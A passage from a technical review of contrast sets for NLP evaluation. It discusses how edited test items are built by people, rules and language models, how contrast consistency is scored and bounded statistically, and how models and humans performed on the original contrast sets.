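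Editing reviews to change their sentiment is also easy for crowd workers, since everybody knows what a positive review is. Gardner and colleagues were concerned about using crowd workers for datasets whose purpose is hard to explain. Crowd workers have since edited passages for CondaQA, a reading-comprehension dataset about negation, so those datasets don't always need experts either. But crowd workers' edits need checking. When Kaushik and colleagues had workers edit SNLI pairs, other workers judged the new labels, and the researchers discarded about 9% of the data. Workers were paid a total of $10,778 for both tasks.

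The crowd experiment also shows how much the choice of sample matters. Kaushik and colleagues compared the places that two workers changed in each review. Of the places that at least one worker changed, both changed only about a quarter (42% in the shortest reviews and 16% in the longest). So two people with identical instructions will write quite different items from the same pivot. The difference is probably smaller for a one-line question, which has fewer places to edit.

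### Why automatic construction looks circular

A program can easily produce label-preserving edits, for instance by translating a sentence into another language and back, because the correct answer stays the same. A label-changing edit needs a new answer, and Gardner and colleagues object that supplying it automatically usually requires a model that can already perform the task. If such a model existed, there would be little left to test, and a less capable one will get some gold labels wrong, most likely on the difficult items that matter most. They concluded that people should write the label-changing edits and leave the easier ones to machines.

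The objection is sound if the program has to work out the new answer by reading. Researchers have tried to avoid this by deriving the new answer from the old one, looking it up in a record that the tested model can't see, or choosing the answer first and having a language model write an item to match.

### Rules that change the text and the answer together

*Linguistically-Informed Transformations (LIT)* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2020) describes a program that edits premise and hypothesis pairs from SNLI and from MNLI, a similar dataset that covers more kinds of text. The program converts a sentence into a formal representation of its meaning using the English Resource Grammar, a hand-written grammar that took more than twenty years to develop. A rule alters that representation, for example by putting the event in the future, and the grammar generates sentences that express the result. The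 program keeps the sentence whose wording is most predictable according to the language model GPT-2.

A second set of rules lets the program determine the new label from only the old label and the type of edit. For example, the premise "Alice is driving a car" contradicts the hypothesis "Alice is playing piano". If the premise becomes "Alice may be driving a car", the label changes to neutral, since she may be doing something else. The label also becomes neutral if one sentence is about the future and the other about the past. Putting both sentences in the passive doesn't change the label.

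But sometimes the content matters. Li and colleagues point out that "Alice died" contradicts "Alice will be eating" despite the difference in tense. Three experts checked 100 of the new pairs and agreed with 92% of the labels after label-preserving edits, but only 76% after label-changing edits, the kind that contrast sets need most.

The scores fell much further than that. RoBERTa-large, a stronger successor to BERT, dropped from 90.9% to 15.1% on MNLI pairs with "may" in the premise, and from 93.2% to 5.4% when the premise was in the future and the hypothesis in the past. With passives it dropped only from 95.3% to 91.0%. Doubtful labels can't account for such low scores, but the labeling standard may, because Li and colleagues assumed that inference follows strict logic. In the part of MNLI that their grammar could parse, fewer than 3% of the sentences were in the future tense and 0.6%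 contained "may", so the model had little chance to learn from the training data how these forms affect the label. The test exposes a gap in the data, but it is less clear whether it also shows a failure to understand the sentences.

The rules also introduce a pattern, because every edit that changes the label changes it to "neutral". After training on edited pairs, RoBERTa-large scored 99% on these items, and Li and colleagues concede that it may have memorised that "may" and mixed tenses mean "neutral". The program could also transform only about a fifth of the pairs, and it failed more often on complicated sentences.

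Geva and colleagues applied rules to reading comprehension. One model breaks a question down into the steps needed to answer it, a rule changes, adds or removes a step, and a second model turns the new steps into a question. For example, "Which singer is younger, Shirley Manson or Jim Kerr?" becomes a question about who is older. The new answer is whichever singer was not the gold label, so the program doesn't need either singer's age. Similarly, if the gold label is the number of interceptions in a game, the program can compute the answer to a new question about whether that number was less than 23.

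This answers the objection well where it works, but many edits have no such rule. For those, a reading-comprehension model answered the steps one by one, so the circularity remained. This model supplied 6% of the answers for DROP and 62% for HotpotQA, a dataset whose questions draw on two paragraphs. Geva and colleagues had three workers judge each item in a sample, and the majority accepted 85% of the items for DROP and 89% for HotpotQA. The rate depended heavily on the kind of edit; in DROP, it was 97% for comparisons with a number but 55% for edits that replaced the last step with a different operation. Checking took a median of 31 seconds per item, which Geva and colleagues estimated was roughly a tenth of the time needed to write one by hand.

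They generated 61,231 items from DROP's development set, but 56,205 of these were yes/no questions, which DROP doesn't contain. They left those out when they tested TASE, whose F1 fell from 83.5 on the original questions to 54.8 on the remaining generated ones. Faulty items caused some of this fall. TASE scored 65.9 on the items that people had approved, compared with 57.3 on an unchecked sample with the same mix of edits. Its score on the approved items is still almost 18 points below its score on the original questions, so the conclusion holds, but the unchecked items made the model look considerably worse than it was.

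The automatic edits also don't fully replace the experts' edits. Training TASE on questions generated the same way raised its F1 on the generated set by about 12 points but barely changed its score on the hand-written DROP sets (from 60.4 to 61.1).

### Answers from a description of the image

*Automatic Generation of Contrast Sets from Scene Graphs* (Bitton et al., 2021) uses GQA, a dataset of questions about images. Each image comes with a scene graph, which lists the objects in the image, their properties and their positions relative to each other. A program can look up the answer to a question in the scene graph without processing the image. The models being tested get only the image and the question.

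Suppose the question is "Is there a fence near the puddle?" and the answer is yes. The program recognises the pattern "Is there X near the Y?", picks another object, such as a wall, and looks for it in the scene graph. If there is no wall, the new question is "Is there a wall near the puddle?" and the answer is no. For a question about whether the puddle is to the left of the zebra, the program can change "left" to "right". If it finds no suitable replacement, it leaves the question unchanged. Six such patterns covered about 29,000 questions, or 22% of GQA's validation set.

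An incomplete scene graph can lead to wrong answers, for example when it omits a wall that is in the picture. Bitton and colleagues therefore had crowd workers answer 553 original questions and their edited versions, without telling them which was which. The workers gave the expected answer to 76.6% of the originals and 72.3% of the edited questions, and errors in the scene graphs accounted for most of the difference. Both figures are below the score of around 90% that people had achieved on the average GQA question. The researchers suspect that the questions that fit their patterns are more ambiguous than average.

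Accuracy fell from 83.9% to 67.2% for LXMERT, one of the best models with public code at the time, and from 64.9% to 51.5% for another model, MAC. These losses are three to four times as large as the workers'. LXMERT did worst when only the relation changed, such as from "left" to "right", falling from 93% to 55%. The program can also make several edits per question with almost no extra work. LXMERT answered every question correctly in 63% of sets with one edit and 46% of sets with up to five, although its accuracy on single questions hardly changed.

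A reading passage rarely comes with anything like a scene graph. To build one, someone would have to read the passage and write down everything a question could be about, which is more work than editing the questions by hand.

### Edits written by language models

A large language model can already do much of the task, so the objection doesn't rule out using one as an editor. The concern now is whether it can produce items that are both correct and hard.

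*Enhancing NLP Robustness and Generalization through LLM-Generated Contrast Sets* (Lin, 2025) describes a small student project in which Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro produced 3,000 edits of SNLI hypotheses in 90 minutes. The prompt specified the label for each new hypothesis, so Gemini had to write a hypothesis to fit the label rather than work out the label itself. Lin reviewed a tenth of the edits by hand and judged them to be of high quality, but gave no error rate. ELECTRA-small's accuracy fell from 89.0% on the ordinary test set to 83.2% on the edits. The prompt may have made the test easier than necessary because it required each contradiction to be obvious, whereas the examples in a contrast set should stay near the point where the label changes.

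In *Zero-shot LLM-guided Counterfactual Generation*, Bhattacharjee, Moraffah and colleagues (2024) told seven language models to make each test item "more challenging" with minimal changes and without altering the correct answer. They kept the original labels because no person was going to check them. The paper calls the resulting sets contrast sets, but they contain only label-preserving edits, so they are closer to a paraphrase test than to the contrast sets of Gardner and colleagues.

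Some of these sets were easier than the original test, so asking GPT-4o for harder examples was clearly not enough to get them. DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, scored 93.4% on the original IMDb reviews and 95.4% on GPT-4o's versions. On AG News, where the task is to assign news articles to topics, its score rose from 94.6% to 95.2%. On SNLI, it fell from 86.3% to 80.6%. A DistilBERT model scored 96.3% on the original IMDb reviews in the experts' collection and 84.8% on the edited ones. This comparison is not quite fair to GPT-4o, because the experts could reverse a review's verdict.

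A large fall in accuracy isn't necessarily a good sign either. DistilBERT scored lowest, at 48.6%, on the SNLI set produced by Llama 2 13B, one of the weakest of the seven generators. Llama's edits also strayed furthest from the original text. They may well have accidentally changed the correct label, in which case DistilBERT's correct answers were marked wrong. Without a human check, Bhattacharjee and colleagues could not separate hard items from mislabelled ones.

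Gill and colleagues made the most careful comparison so far, using GPT-4-Turbo to write new questions and edits in the style of CondaQA and DROP. They first prompted the model with the instructions given to human annotators, which worked badly, and then split the job into small steps. To change what a passage negates, for example, the model identified what was negated, wrote a question with that as its answer, and rewrote the sentence so that the question had a different answer. For most tasks, the model also produced several versions, and further calls to it filtered out those that broke a rule. The researchers read 926 edits during this work.

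Simple edits, such as rewording or removing a negation, were usually valid. Changes to the order of events were only moderately reliable, and added reasoning steps were the least reliable. In a separate study, 16 researchers and doctoral students accepted 78% of the machine's added steps and 84% of the human-written ones. One of the paper's authors was stricter and accepted 53% of the machine's steps. For the CondaQA edits, the judges tended to prefer the machine's versions, which followed the guidelines more closely.

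Gill and colleagues then kept only items that one of the researchers considered valid and on which at least two of three paid annotators gave the same answer. They tested five language models on these items and on human-written ones. The table shows the percentage of sets in which a model answered every item correctly.

| Model | DROP, human-written | DROP, machine-written | CondaQA, human-written | CondaQA, machine-written |
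|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-Turbo | 28.0 | 56.0 | 39.5 | 45.5 |
| GPT-4o | 34.0 | 60.0 | 37.2 | 47.7 |
| o3-mini | 60.0 | 76.0 | 41.9 | 52.3 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 28.0 | 30.0 | 51.2 | 36.4 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 22.0 | 44.0 | 39.5 | 38.6 |

The machine-written sets were easier in eight of the ten comparisons. Llama was the best of the five models on the human-written CondaQA sets but the worst on the machine-written ones. Each dataset had only about 50 machine-written sets, so one set changes a score by about two points, and the smaller differences mean little.

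The DROP columns probably exaggerate the gap. The human-written items came from an unusually hard part of the dataset, where GPT-4o's F1 on the original questions was 61.7, compared with 83.1 on a sample of 1,000 ordinary DROP questions. Its F1 on the machine-written questions was 84.8, so it found them about as hard as ordinary DROP questions. The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of the edits, because GPT-4-Turbo wrote the original questions in the machine-written set as well as the edited ones.

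Current models would probably produce more valid items than GPT-4-Turbo, which dates from 2024. The items wouldn't necessarily be harder, since Gill and colleagues found the machine's sets easier even after removing the invalid ones. The saving is also limited, because writing the items cost very little but the 1,242 human answers needed to confirm the gold labels cost $1,744. Changing the prompt repeatedly until the items were difficult enough for models would require new human answers each round. It would also let model performance shape the items, which the hand procedure avoids.

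## Contrast consistency: scoring the whole set

A model can answer half the items in a collection of contrast sets correctly without responding to a single edit, because accuracy counts each item separately. Gardner and colleagues therefore also score each set as a whole. The model passes a set only if it answers every item correctly, and contrast consistency is the share of sets it passes:

contrast consistency = (sets with no wrong answer) / (all sets).

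The pivot counts as one of the items. Suppose its answer is "yes" and five edited questions all have the answer "no". A program that outputs "no" regardless of the question gets all five edits right, so its failure shows up only if the pivot is counted.

Yes/no answers are clearly right or wrong, but for DROP, Quoref and ROPES, Gardner and colleagues count an answer as correct if its F1 is above 0.8. If the gold answer is "John Elway" and a model predicts "quarterback John Elway", precision is 2/3, recall is 1 and F1 is exactly 0.8, so the answer fails. It would pass under the rule Geva and colleagues used for their machine-made sets, which requires an F1 of at least 0.8. The accuracy score for ROPES counts only exact matches, so an inexact answer with an F1 above 0.8 counts as correct for consistency but not for accuracy.

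Elazar, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Back to Square One*, avoid a threshold by giving each group of similar items the score of its worst item. If a model's F1 is 1 on the pivot and 0.67 on the edit, the set gets 0.67 instead of 0. When every answer is either right or wrong, the two definitions give the same score.

### How consistency depends on accuracy

Suppose each pair contains two yes/no questions with opposite answers. A program that always says "yes" has an accuracy of 50% and a consistency of 0%. One that flips a coin for each question also has an accuracy of 50%, but its consistency is 25%, because it has to guess both answers correctly. A third program flips a coin for the original question and gives the opposite answer to the edited one. Its accuracy and consistency are both 50%, because its two answers are either both right or both wrong.

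Other tests also guard against guessing by requiring several correct answers. *Improving Score Reliability of Multiple Choice Benchmarks with Consistency Evaluation* (2025) applies this method to repeated trials of the same question. A model that guesses among five options has about one chance in ten million of being right ten times in a row.

Accuracy does limit how high or low consistency can be. Let a be the model's accuracy on the pivots and b its accuracy on the edited items, with one edit per pivot. The model gets the pivot wrong in a share 1 − a of the pairs and the edit wrong in a share 1 − b. If these errors never fall in the same pair, it passes only the remaining a + b − 1. If they overlap as much as possible, it passes a share equal to the smaller of a and b. So

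max(0, a + b − 1) ≤ consistency ≤ min(a, b).

If errors on the pivot and the edit are independent, consistency is ab. Real models usually deviate from this value. A model will often miss both questions about a hard passage, which raises consistency above ab. A tendency to give both questions the same answer lowers consistency.

When accuracy is high, the limits on consistency are close together, so measuring it adds little information. Elazar and colleagues tested RoBERTa-large on the Winograd Schema Challenge, where it got 89.7% of the sentences right but only 79.4% of the twin pairs. At that accuracy, consistency must be between 79.4% and 89.7%, and independent errors would give 80.5%. The percentages fit 244 of 272 sentences and 108 of 136 pairs, so each of the 28 errors must have been in a different pair. The ten-point drop is therefore about what the accuracy alone would predict and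 is not evidence of a shortcut. A high group score doesn't rule out shortcuts either, because, as Elazar and colleagues note, a model still passes if artifacts give away the answer to every item in a group.

### The parser and the prepositional phrases

Consistency is much more informative for the parsing sets, which test where a parser attaches prepositional phrases. In "We ate spaghetti with forks" and "We ate spaghetti with meatballs", only the last word determines whether the phrase should attach to "ate" or to "spaghetti".

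Gardner and colleagues built 150 pairs of this kind from existing collections of parsed English sentences. In 75 pairs, the edit moves the correct attachment from the verb to a noun. In the other 75 it does the reverse, as when "They demanded talks with local US commanders" becomes "They demanded talks with great urgency". The researchers tested a neural parser of a design that links 95.7% of words to the right parent on a standard benchmark, the Penn Treebank. The parser attached the phrase correctly in 64.7% of the original sentences and 46.0% of the edited ones, and its consistency was 17.3%.

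Gardner and colleagues do not give the counts behind these percentages, but with 150 pairs it is possible to reconstruct them:

| | Edited sentence right | Edited sentence wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Original right** | 26 | 71 | 97 |
| **Original wrong** | 43 | 10 | 53 |
| **Total** | 69 | 81 | 150 |

The reconstruction works because the 64.7% is the parser's accuracy on the 150 originals, not on a whole test set. With these accuracies, the parser had to pass at least 16 pairs and could have passed up to 69. If its errors on the two members of a pair were independent, it would have passed about 45 pairs, or 30%. It passed 26, which is 19 fewer, and chance alone would typically shift the number by only about three.

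A parser produces such a shortfall if it tends to keep the same attachment after the edit. If it always chose one of the two plausible words, it would have kept its attachment in the 114 pairs with exactly one right answer, switched correctly in 26 and switched the wrong way in 10. It would therefore have changed its attachment in only 36 pairs, although the correct attachment changed in all 150. Gardner and colleagues likewise conclude that the parser mostly relies on whether "demanded" or "talks" is more strongly associated with "with", and largely ignores what follows.

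However, the parser may also answer wrongly by choosing a third word. To get credit, it has to link "with" to "commanders" and "commanders" to "talks", and it can fail at either step. Some of the 114 pairs may therefore combine one correct attachment with an unrelated error, in which case the parser kept its attachment less often than the table suggests. Unrelated errors are unlikely to explain the shortfall, because if they came from difficulties that the two sentences share, they would tend to produce pairs with two wrong answers, and there were only 10 of those.

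The parser also did better on the originals than on the edits. Its two accuracies add up to 110.7%, whereas they would add up to 100% if it had kept the same attachment after every edit. The originals come from ordinary text, where the usual attachment for a group of words is more often the right one. Even so, they were harder than average. The parser correctly attached 79% of all prepositions in the original data, compared with 64.7% of the ambiguous ones chosen for the test.

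Ordinary test data can easily hide a habit like this. In Collins and Brooks's *Prepositional Phrase Attachment through a Backed-Off Model*, a program was right on 72.2% of 3,097 test phrases from the *Wall Street Journal* by choosing the more common attachment for each preposition. On a separate development set, the verb, noun and preposition alone gave the right attachment 88.2% of the time when the same three words had already occurred together in the training data. Neither method could pass a pair like the spaghetti sentences, because the two sentences share all three words.

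Gardner and colleagues did not test people on the parsing pairs. Collins and Brooks cite an average accuracy of 93.2% for three experts who judged 300 ordinary examples and saw the whole sentence each time. If people were as accurate on each half of the contrast pairs, their consistency would be at least 86%.

Newer models seem to handle this ambiguity far better. *Statistical Parsing for Logical Information Retrieval* (2026) reports that GPT-4 chose the right attachment in 19 of 20 ambiguous sentences, while the Stanford parser, an older program, did so in 10. These were single sentences, so the result doesn't give a consistency score. With only 20 sentences, GPT-4's true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from 76% to 99%.

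### Comparing models with different accuracies

A more accurate model will usually be more consistent even if it is no better at following edits. Johnson and Marasović (2023), in *How Much Consistency Is Your Accuracy Worth?*, propose a second score, relative consistency, to separate the two. Suppose a model gives k correct answers to n pairs. If every way of distributing these k answers over the 2n items is equally likely, the probability of passing exactly c pairs is

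P(c) = C(n, c) · C(n − c, k − 2c) · 2^(k − 2c) / C(2n, k),

where C(n, c) is the number of ways to choose c things from n. The first factor chooses the pairs that the model passes, the second chooses the pairs with one correct answer, and the power of 2 allows for either item in those pairs to be the correct one. Relative consistency is the probability of passing no more pairs than the model actually did. A value near 100% means that the correct answers fall in the same pairs more often than chance would put them there, and a value near 0% means the opposite.

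In one of Johnson and Marasović's invented examples, a model with 65% accuracy passes 45 of 100 pairs, and another with 75% accuracy passes 55. They acknowledge that the second model is more useful. But its relative consistency is 37%, compared with 93% for the first, so its higher consistency comes from its higher accuracy.

They also applied the score to the results of Gardner and colleagues. The parser's consistency of 17.3% and the ROPES model's 17.6% look equally poor, but the parser's relative consistency is close to 0% and the ROPES model's is 97.8%. The parser's result agrees with the table of counts. The ROPES result is less convincing. Chance would give a consistency of about 16%, so the model exceeded it by less than two points. That small excess produces an extreme value only because there are 974 pairs, and with a tenth as many the value would be unremarkable. The excess could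 also come from the scoring, since the ROPES accuracies count exact matches and the consistency score is more lenient. Johnson and Marasović also had to assume that the model's accuracy on the whole test set held for the pivots.

Their calculation treats all items as equally difficult, which they acknowledge is unrealistic. If some pairs are harder than others, relative consistency will be high even for a model with no special ability to follow edits, so a low value is stronger evidence than a high one.

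### Larger sets and stricter scores

Each additional item in a set is another chance to fail. The table shows how contrast consistency changes with set size for a model that answers 90% of the items in each position correctly, and for a program that answers yes/no questions by flipping a coin.

| Items per set, with pivot | Lowest possible | Independent errors | Highest possible | Coin flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
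| 2 | 80% | 81% | 90% | 25% |
| 3 | 70% | 73% | 90% | 13% |
| 6 | 40% | 53% | 90% | 2% |

ROPES sets have two items and BoolQ sets have almost six on average, so their consistency scores are not comparable. Even within one dataset, two models' scores are comparable only if both models were tested on the same sets. Gardner and colleagues describe consistency as an upper bound on how well a model's boundary matches the correct one near the pivot. Larger sets have an advantage because each additional item can tighten this bound.

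Errors within a large set are often related. On BoolQ, Gardner and colleagues' model got 71.1% of the 339 edited questions right and passed 59.0% of the 70 sets, or about 41. All of its roughly 98 errors on edited questions must therefore be in the other 29 sets, an average of more than three per set. The model mostly got either all of a set right or several of its items wrong. If its errors had been independent, it would have passed only about one set in six.

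Some researchers consider all-or-nothing scores too strict. Zhu, Zhang and Tang (2025), in *Test-Time Matching*, examined tests that use groups of two images and two captions, where a model rates how well each caption fits each image. Under the usual score, both correct combinations must have higher ratings than both wrong ones, which happens by chance in one group in six. Zhu and colleagues instead add up the ratings for each of the two possible pairings and require only that the correct pairing has the higher total, which happens by chance half the time. This change raised GPT-4.1's score on the Winoground test from 69.75 to 91.38, above the human estimate of 85.5.

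Part of that rise comes from the easier standard, but the objection has some merit, because a model can detect a difference between two items and still fail the pair. For two yes/no questions, the equivalent would be to tell the model that exactly one answer is "yes" and have it choose which. A model that assigns "yes" a probability of 90% for one question and 70% for the other could then succeed, although it would answer "yes" to both if it saw them separately. The looser score is a good measure of whether the model detects the edit. Contrast consistency also requires the model to place the boundary between "yes" and "no" correctly, and users who ask one question at a time depend on that.

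### How precise the scores are

A consistency score is a proportion of sets, so its precision depends on the number of sets and not on the number of items. If a model passes a share p of n sets, the standard error is

√(p(1 − p) / n),

and the usual 95% interval extends about two standard errors either way. For BoolQ, with p = 0.59 and n = 70, the standard error is about 6 points and the margin is 11 to 12. The ROPES score, based on 974 sets, has a margin of only 2.4 points.

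This formula makes small tests look more precise than they are. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated many tests with known true scores. With 100 questions, the formula's 95% intervals contained the true score only 92.5% of the time. If a model passes every set, the formula gives a margin of zero. Bowyer and colleagues recommend alternatives such as the Wilson interval, which works better for small samples. The Wilson interval is 47% to 69% for BoolQ and 12% to 24% for the parser. The parser's interval is still clearly below the 30% that independent errors would give.

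Accuracy on edited items needs even more care, because edits of the same pivot are not independent. If all 339 BoolQ edits were independent, the margin of error for the 71.1% would be about 5 points. If each set behaved like a single observation, it would be almost 11, and the clustering of errors suggests that the true margin is closer to 11. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) found a similar effect in the ordinary DROP test, where many questions share a passage. Accounting for this raised the standard error from 0.44 to 1.34 points. One remedy is to estimate the error by repeatedly drawing whole groups at random instead of single items, as *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) does with paraphrases of the same question. Consistency avoids the problem within a set by counting each set once, but sets about the same passage may still be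 related.

When two models are tested on the same sets, Miller advises comparing them item by item rather than by their averages. For consistency, this means counting the sets that only one of the models passes. Suppose model A passes seven more of the 70 BoolQ sets than model B. This is fairly strong evidence that A is more consistent if B passes no set that A fails, but weak evidence if A alone passes 17 sets and B alone passes 10.

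### Wrong gold labels

A wrong gold label lowers accuracy by one item at most, but it can make a model fail a whole set. For example, a model could fail the set containing the doubtful question about *The Fate of the Furious* even if it answers every other question in that set correctly. If 5% of labels were wrong, independently of each other, a perfect reader would pass only about 90% of pairs and about 74% of six-item sets. Clark and colleagues found plain errors in about 5% of the BoolQ labels they checked. If the edited questions have a similar error rate, even a perfect reader may score no higher than about 75% consistency on BoolQ.

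Reading-comprehension labels are often unreliable. *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues, 2025) examined 250 DROP questions, removed 41 as badly written and corrected the labels of 6 others. In the reading datasets it checked, most problems arose because the gold labels left out acceptable answers. A model can still be marked correct on a faulty question if it happens to give the listed answer, but to pass a contrast set it must do this for every faulty question in the set.

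Vendrow and colleagues found the faults by running several language models on the questions and inspecting every item that at least one model got wrong. Contrast sets are small enough to check the same way, though the method misses a wrong label when every model's answer matches it.

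## What models and people scored on the first contrast sets

In 2020 Gardner and colleagues tested one model for each of their ten datasets, on both the original test set and the edited items. Each model was at or near the best score of its time and was trained only on the dataset's original training items. Every model scored lower on the edited items. The table shows results for the five reading datasets. The edited scores leave out the pivots, while consistency includes them.

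| Dataset | Model | Measure | Original | Edited | Fall | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | MTMSN | F1 | 79.9 | 54.2 | 25.7 | 39.0 |
| Quoref | XLNet-QA | F1 | 70.5 | 55.4 | 15.1 | 29.9 |
| ROPES | RoBERTa | exact match | 47.7 | 32.5 | 15.2 | 17.6 |
| BoolQ | RoBERTa | accuracy | 86.1 | 71.1 | 15.0 | 59.0 |
| MC-TACO | RoBERTa | exact match | 38.0 | 14.0 | 24.0 | 8.0 |

MTMSN adds components for arithmetic and counting to BERT, and XLNet is another language model of the same generation. On the other five datasets, scores fell by 18.7 points for the parser, 15.3 for questions about pairs of photographs, 9.9 for the order of events in news articles, 9.6 for IMDb and 4.6 for PERSPECTRUM. Of these five, IMDb and PERSPECTRUM had the smallest falls, and their consistency was 77.8% and 78.8% respectively.

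Gardner and colleagues concluded from the fall in accuracy that models had "overfit" to artifacts in the existing datasets. But harder questions, wrong gold labels or a different mix of answers can also lower accuracy.

### What the original scores include

For at least two of the five datasets, the original score covers the whole test set, not just the pivots. XLNet-QA's 70.5 is the score that Dasigi and colleagues published with Quoref. MTMSN's 79.9 matches the 79.99 that *Numerical reasoning in machine reading comprehension tasks* (Al-Negheimish, Madhyastha and Russo, 2021) reports for it on DROP's 9,622 hidden test questions. If the editors chose pivots harder than average, the edits did not cause all of the fall in scores.

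This may well have happened with DROP. In the small sample of hand-written DROP sets that Gill and colleagues used, the unedited questions were unusually hard. GPT-4o scored about 21 F1 points lower on them than on ordinary DROP questions, a gap almost as large as MTMSN's whole fall of 25.7 points. The sample may not be typical, and MTMSN is a very different model, but its fall probably overstates the effect of the edits.

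BoolQ shows a weaker sign of the same problem. In *CLINE*, Wang, Ding and colleagues (2021) tested three models on its contrast sets. The models' original scores of 60.9%, 69.6% and 73.9% exactly match 42, 48 and 51 correct answers out of 69, so the team apparently used only the pivots. RoBERTa-base fell from 69.6% to 60.6% on the edited items, a drop of 9 points instead of 15. However, it was a weak BoolQ model to begin with, and the team chose the training run that did best on the edited items, which makes the fall look smaller.

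The balance of answers also changed in BoolQ. According to Khashabi and colleagues, always giving the more common answer scores 62.2% on the original questions but only 50.7% on the expert edits. A model that leans towards "yes" therefore loses accuracy even if it understands the edited questions just as well. This loss would be largest if the model got every "yes" question right. To score 86.1% on the original test set, it would then need to get about 63% of the "no" questions right, and at those rates it would score about 82% on an evenly split set. The change in balance can therefore explain at most five points of the 15-point drop.

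The MC-TACO fall looks dramatic partly because a model must judge every candidate answer correctly to get credit for a question, so small losses on single candidates multiply. If each question had five candidates and errors were independent, a fall from 38% to 14% would mean that accuracy on single candidates fell from about 82% to 68%. This is still a large fall, but much closer to those on the other datasets.

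The original ROPES test set already differed from the training set. *Multi-Step Inference for Reasoning Over Paragraphs* (2020) reports that 85% of the training answers are noun phrases, compared with less than half of the test answers. Models often have to copy test answers from the question, which they rarely have to do in training. The paper therefore recommends treating the ROPES test set as an out-of-domain test and the development set as the in-domain test. The 47.7 on the original test set is thus an out-of-domain score, and it was low even before the questions were edited. Most ROPES questions have two sensible answers, so a model that guessed between them and copied its choice exactly would score about 50. The 32.5 on the edited questions is well below that, so the model must often have given some other answer or copied the wrong words.

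### The DROP edits by kind

The best evidence about the cause of the DROP fall comes from the 100 edited items that Gardner and colleagues sorted by kind:

| Kind of edit | Items | MTMSN's F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Added reasoning step | 38 | 67.5 |
| Reversed meaning | 37 | 53.2 |
| Reordered events | 25 | 47.3 |

The average over these 100 items is 57.2, close to the 54.2 for all 947, so the sample seems fairly typical.

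Among the edited questions, MTMSN did best on those with an added step. This suggests that its lower scores on edited questions weren't simply due to greater difficulty, since an added step makes a question more work, while reversing a question or swapping two dates does not.

We would expect the low score on reordered events if MTMSN had learned to rely on the order in which the passage mentions them. Some of the edits break that pattern, and MTMSN then scored no better than guessing between the two events at random, which would get about 50.

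With so few items, the order of the three scores is uncertain. A difference as large as the 20 points between added steps and reordered events would arise by chance about one time in ten. The kinds of edit also differ in other ways. MTMSN's training data included football questions that required the added steps, and some of the reversals replaced a number with a list of names, which is harder to get exactly right. Gardner and colleagues don't give MTMSN's scores on the pivots of each kind, so we can't tell how far its score fell on each. Still, the breakdown makes it hard to attribute the whole fall to extra difficulty.

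### People on the same items

To test the rival explanation, Gardner and colleagues answered questions from four of the datasets themselves. For each dataset, they took at least 100 original items and one edited version of each, and nobody answered items they had edited. They scored their answers with the same measures they used for the models.

| Dataset | People, original | People, edited | People's fall | Model's fall |
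|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDb | 94.3 | 93.9 | 0.4 | 9.6 |
| PERSPECTRUM | 91.5 | 90.3 | 1.2 | 4.6 |
| Quoref | 95.2 | 88.4 | 6.8 | 15.1 |
| ROPES | 76.0 | 73.0 | 3.0 | 15.2 |

The comparison is clearest for IMDb, because BERT (93.8) and the researchers (94.3) scored almost the same on the original reviews. After the edits, BERT made more than twice as many errors, while the researchers made about as many as before. On PERSPECTRUM, people and the model also had similar scores at first, and the model's score again fell more. But these are the two datasets where the models had the least trouble.

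The Quoref results are less clear. The model's score fell by more than twice as many points as people's did. But people's shortfall from 100 more than doubled, from 4.8 to 11.6 points, while the model's grew by about half, from 29.5 to 44.6. So whether the edits hurt the model more than people depends on whether we compare points lost or the proportional growth in the shortfall. People scored lower on the edited Quoref items than on the originals, although Gardner and colleagues describe human performance as comparable.

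ROPES gives the same answer either way. The people went from 24% wrong to 27% wrong, and the model from 52.3% to 67.5%.

These human scores are rough. With 100 items, the margin of error for the drop in human scores is about 7 points on Quoref and 12 on ROPES. The model's score dropped 8.3 points more than the human score on Quoref and 12.2 more on ROPES, and both differences are a little under two standard errors. The true margins of error may be somewhat smaller, since each person's items came in pairs and some datasets may have had more than 100 items. The researchers who took the test also knew what the project was about and would have been looking for small changes, so ordinary readers' scores might have dropped more.

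The more serious gap is that no one measured human performance on the contrast sets for DROP, BoolQ or MC-TACO. Human scores would have been most useful for DROP and MC-TACO, because model scores fell most on those two of the ten datasets and DROP's editors deliberately added reasoning steps.

Khashabi and colleagues give no human score for the expert edits of BoolQ, but they measured human accuracy on their own crowd-edited questions, which is a partial substitute. People scored 89.0% on the original BoolQ questions and 89.4% on the crowd-edited ones, while RoBERTa fell from 86.1% to 68.7%. The comparison probably overstates people's advantage, because the edited questions had passed a strict check for agreement and the workers had written them with RoBERTa's weaknesses in mind. The human score was also based on the majority answer of five workers, which is usually more accurate than one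 person's answer.

### Models that never saw the training items

A model can only learn a dataset's artifacts from its training items, so if a model that has never seen those items loses as much on the edited questions, the artifacts can't be the main cause. Khashabi, Min and colleagues (2020), in *UnifiedQA*, tested such a model on three of the reading datasets. UnifiedQA has 11 billion parameters (adjustable numbers) and learned from eight other question-answering datasets, including SQuAD and BoolQ. The paper uses F1 for Quoref and ROPES, and ROUGE-L, another measure of word overlap, for DROP. The DROP and ROPES rows are therefore not comparable with the 2020 scores.

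| Dataset | Original | Edited | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | 32.5 | 40.1 | +7.6 |
| Quoref | 63.5 | 55.3 | −8.2 |
| ROPES | 67.0 | 45.5 | −21.5 |

On Quoref, UnifiedQA's score fell about half as much as that of XLNet-QA, which was trained on Quoref, and about as much as the human readers' score. Three other versions of UnifiedQA, each trained on fewer kinds of question, lost 10 to 11 points, excluding one that had learned only to answer "yes" or "no". So a good part of the drop on Quoref, perhaps half or more, probably comes from harder or noisier questions.

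The rest looks like the effect of artifacts. XLNet-QA scored 7 points higher than UnifiedQA on the original Quoref questions but no better on the edited ones (55.4 and 55.3). Any advantage it gained from training on Quoref did not carry over to slightly different questions. Relying on patterns that work only on Quoref's original questions would produce this result, but the two models also differ greatly in size, so this is not a controlled comparison.

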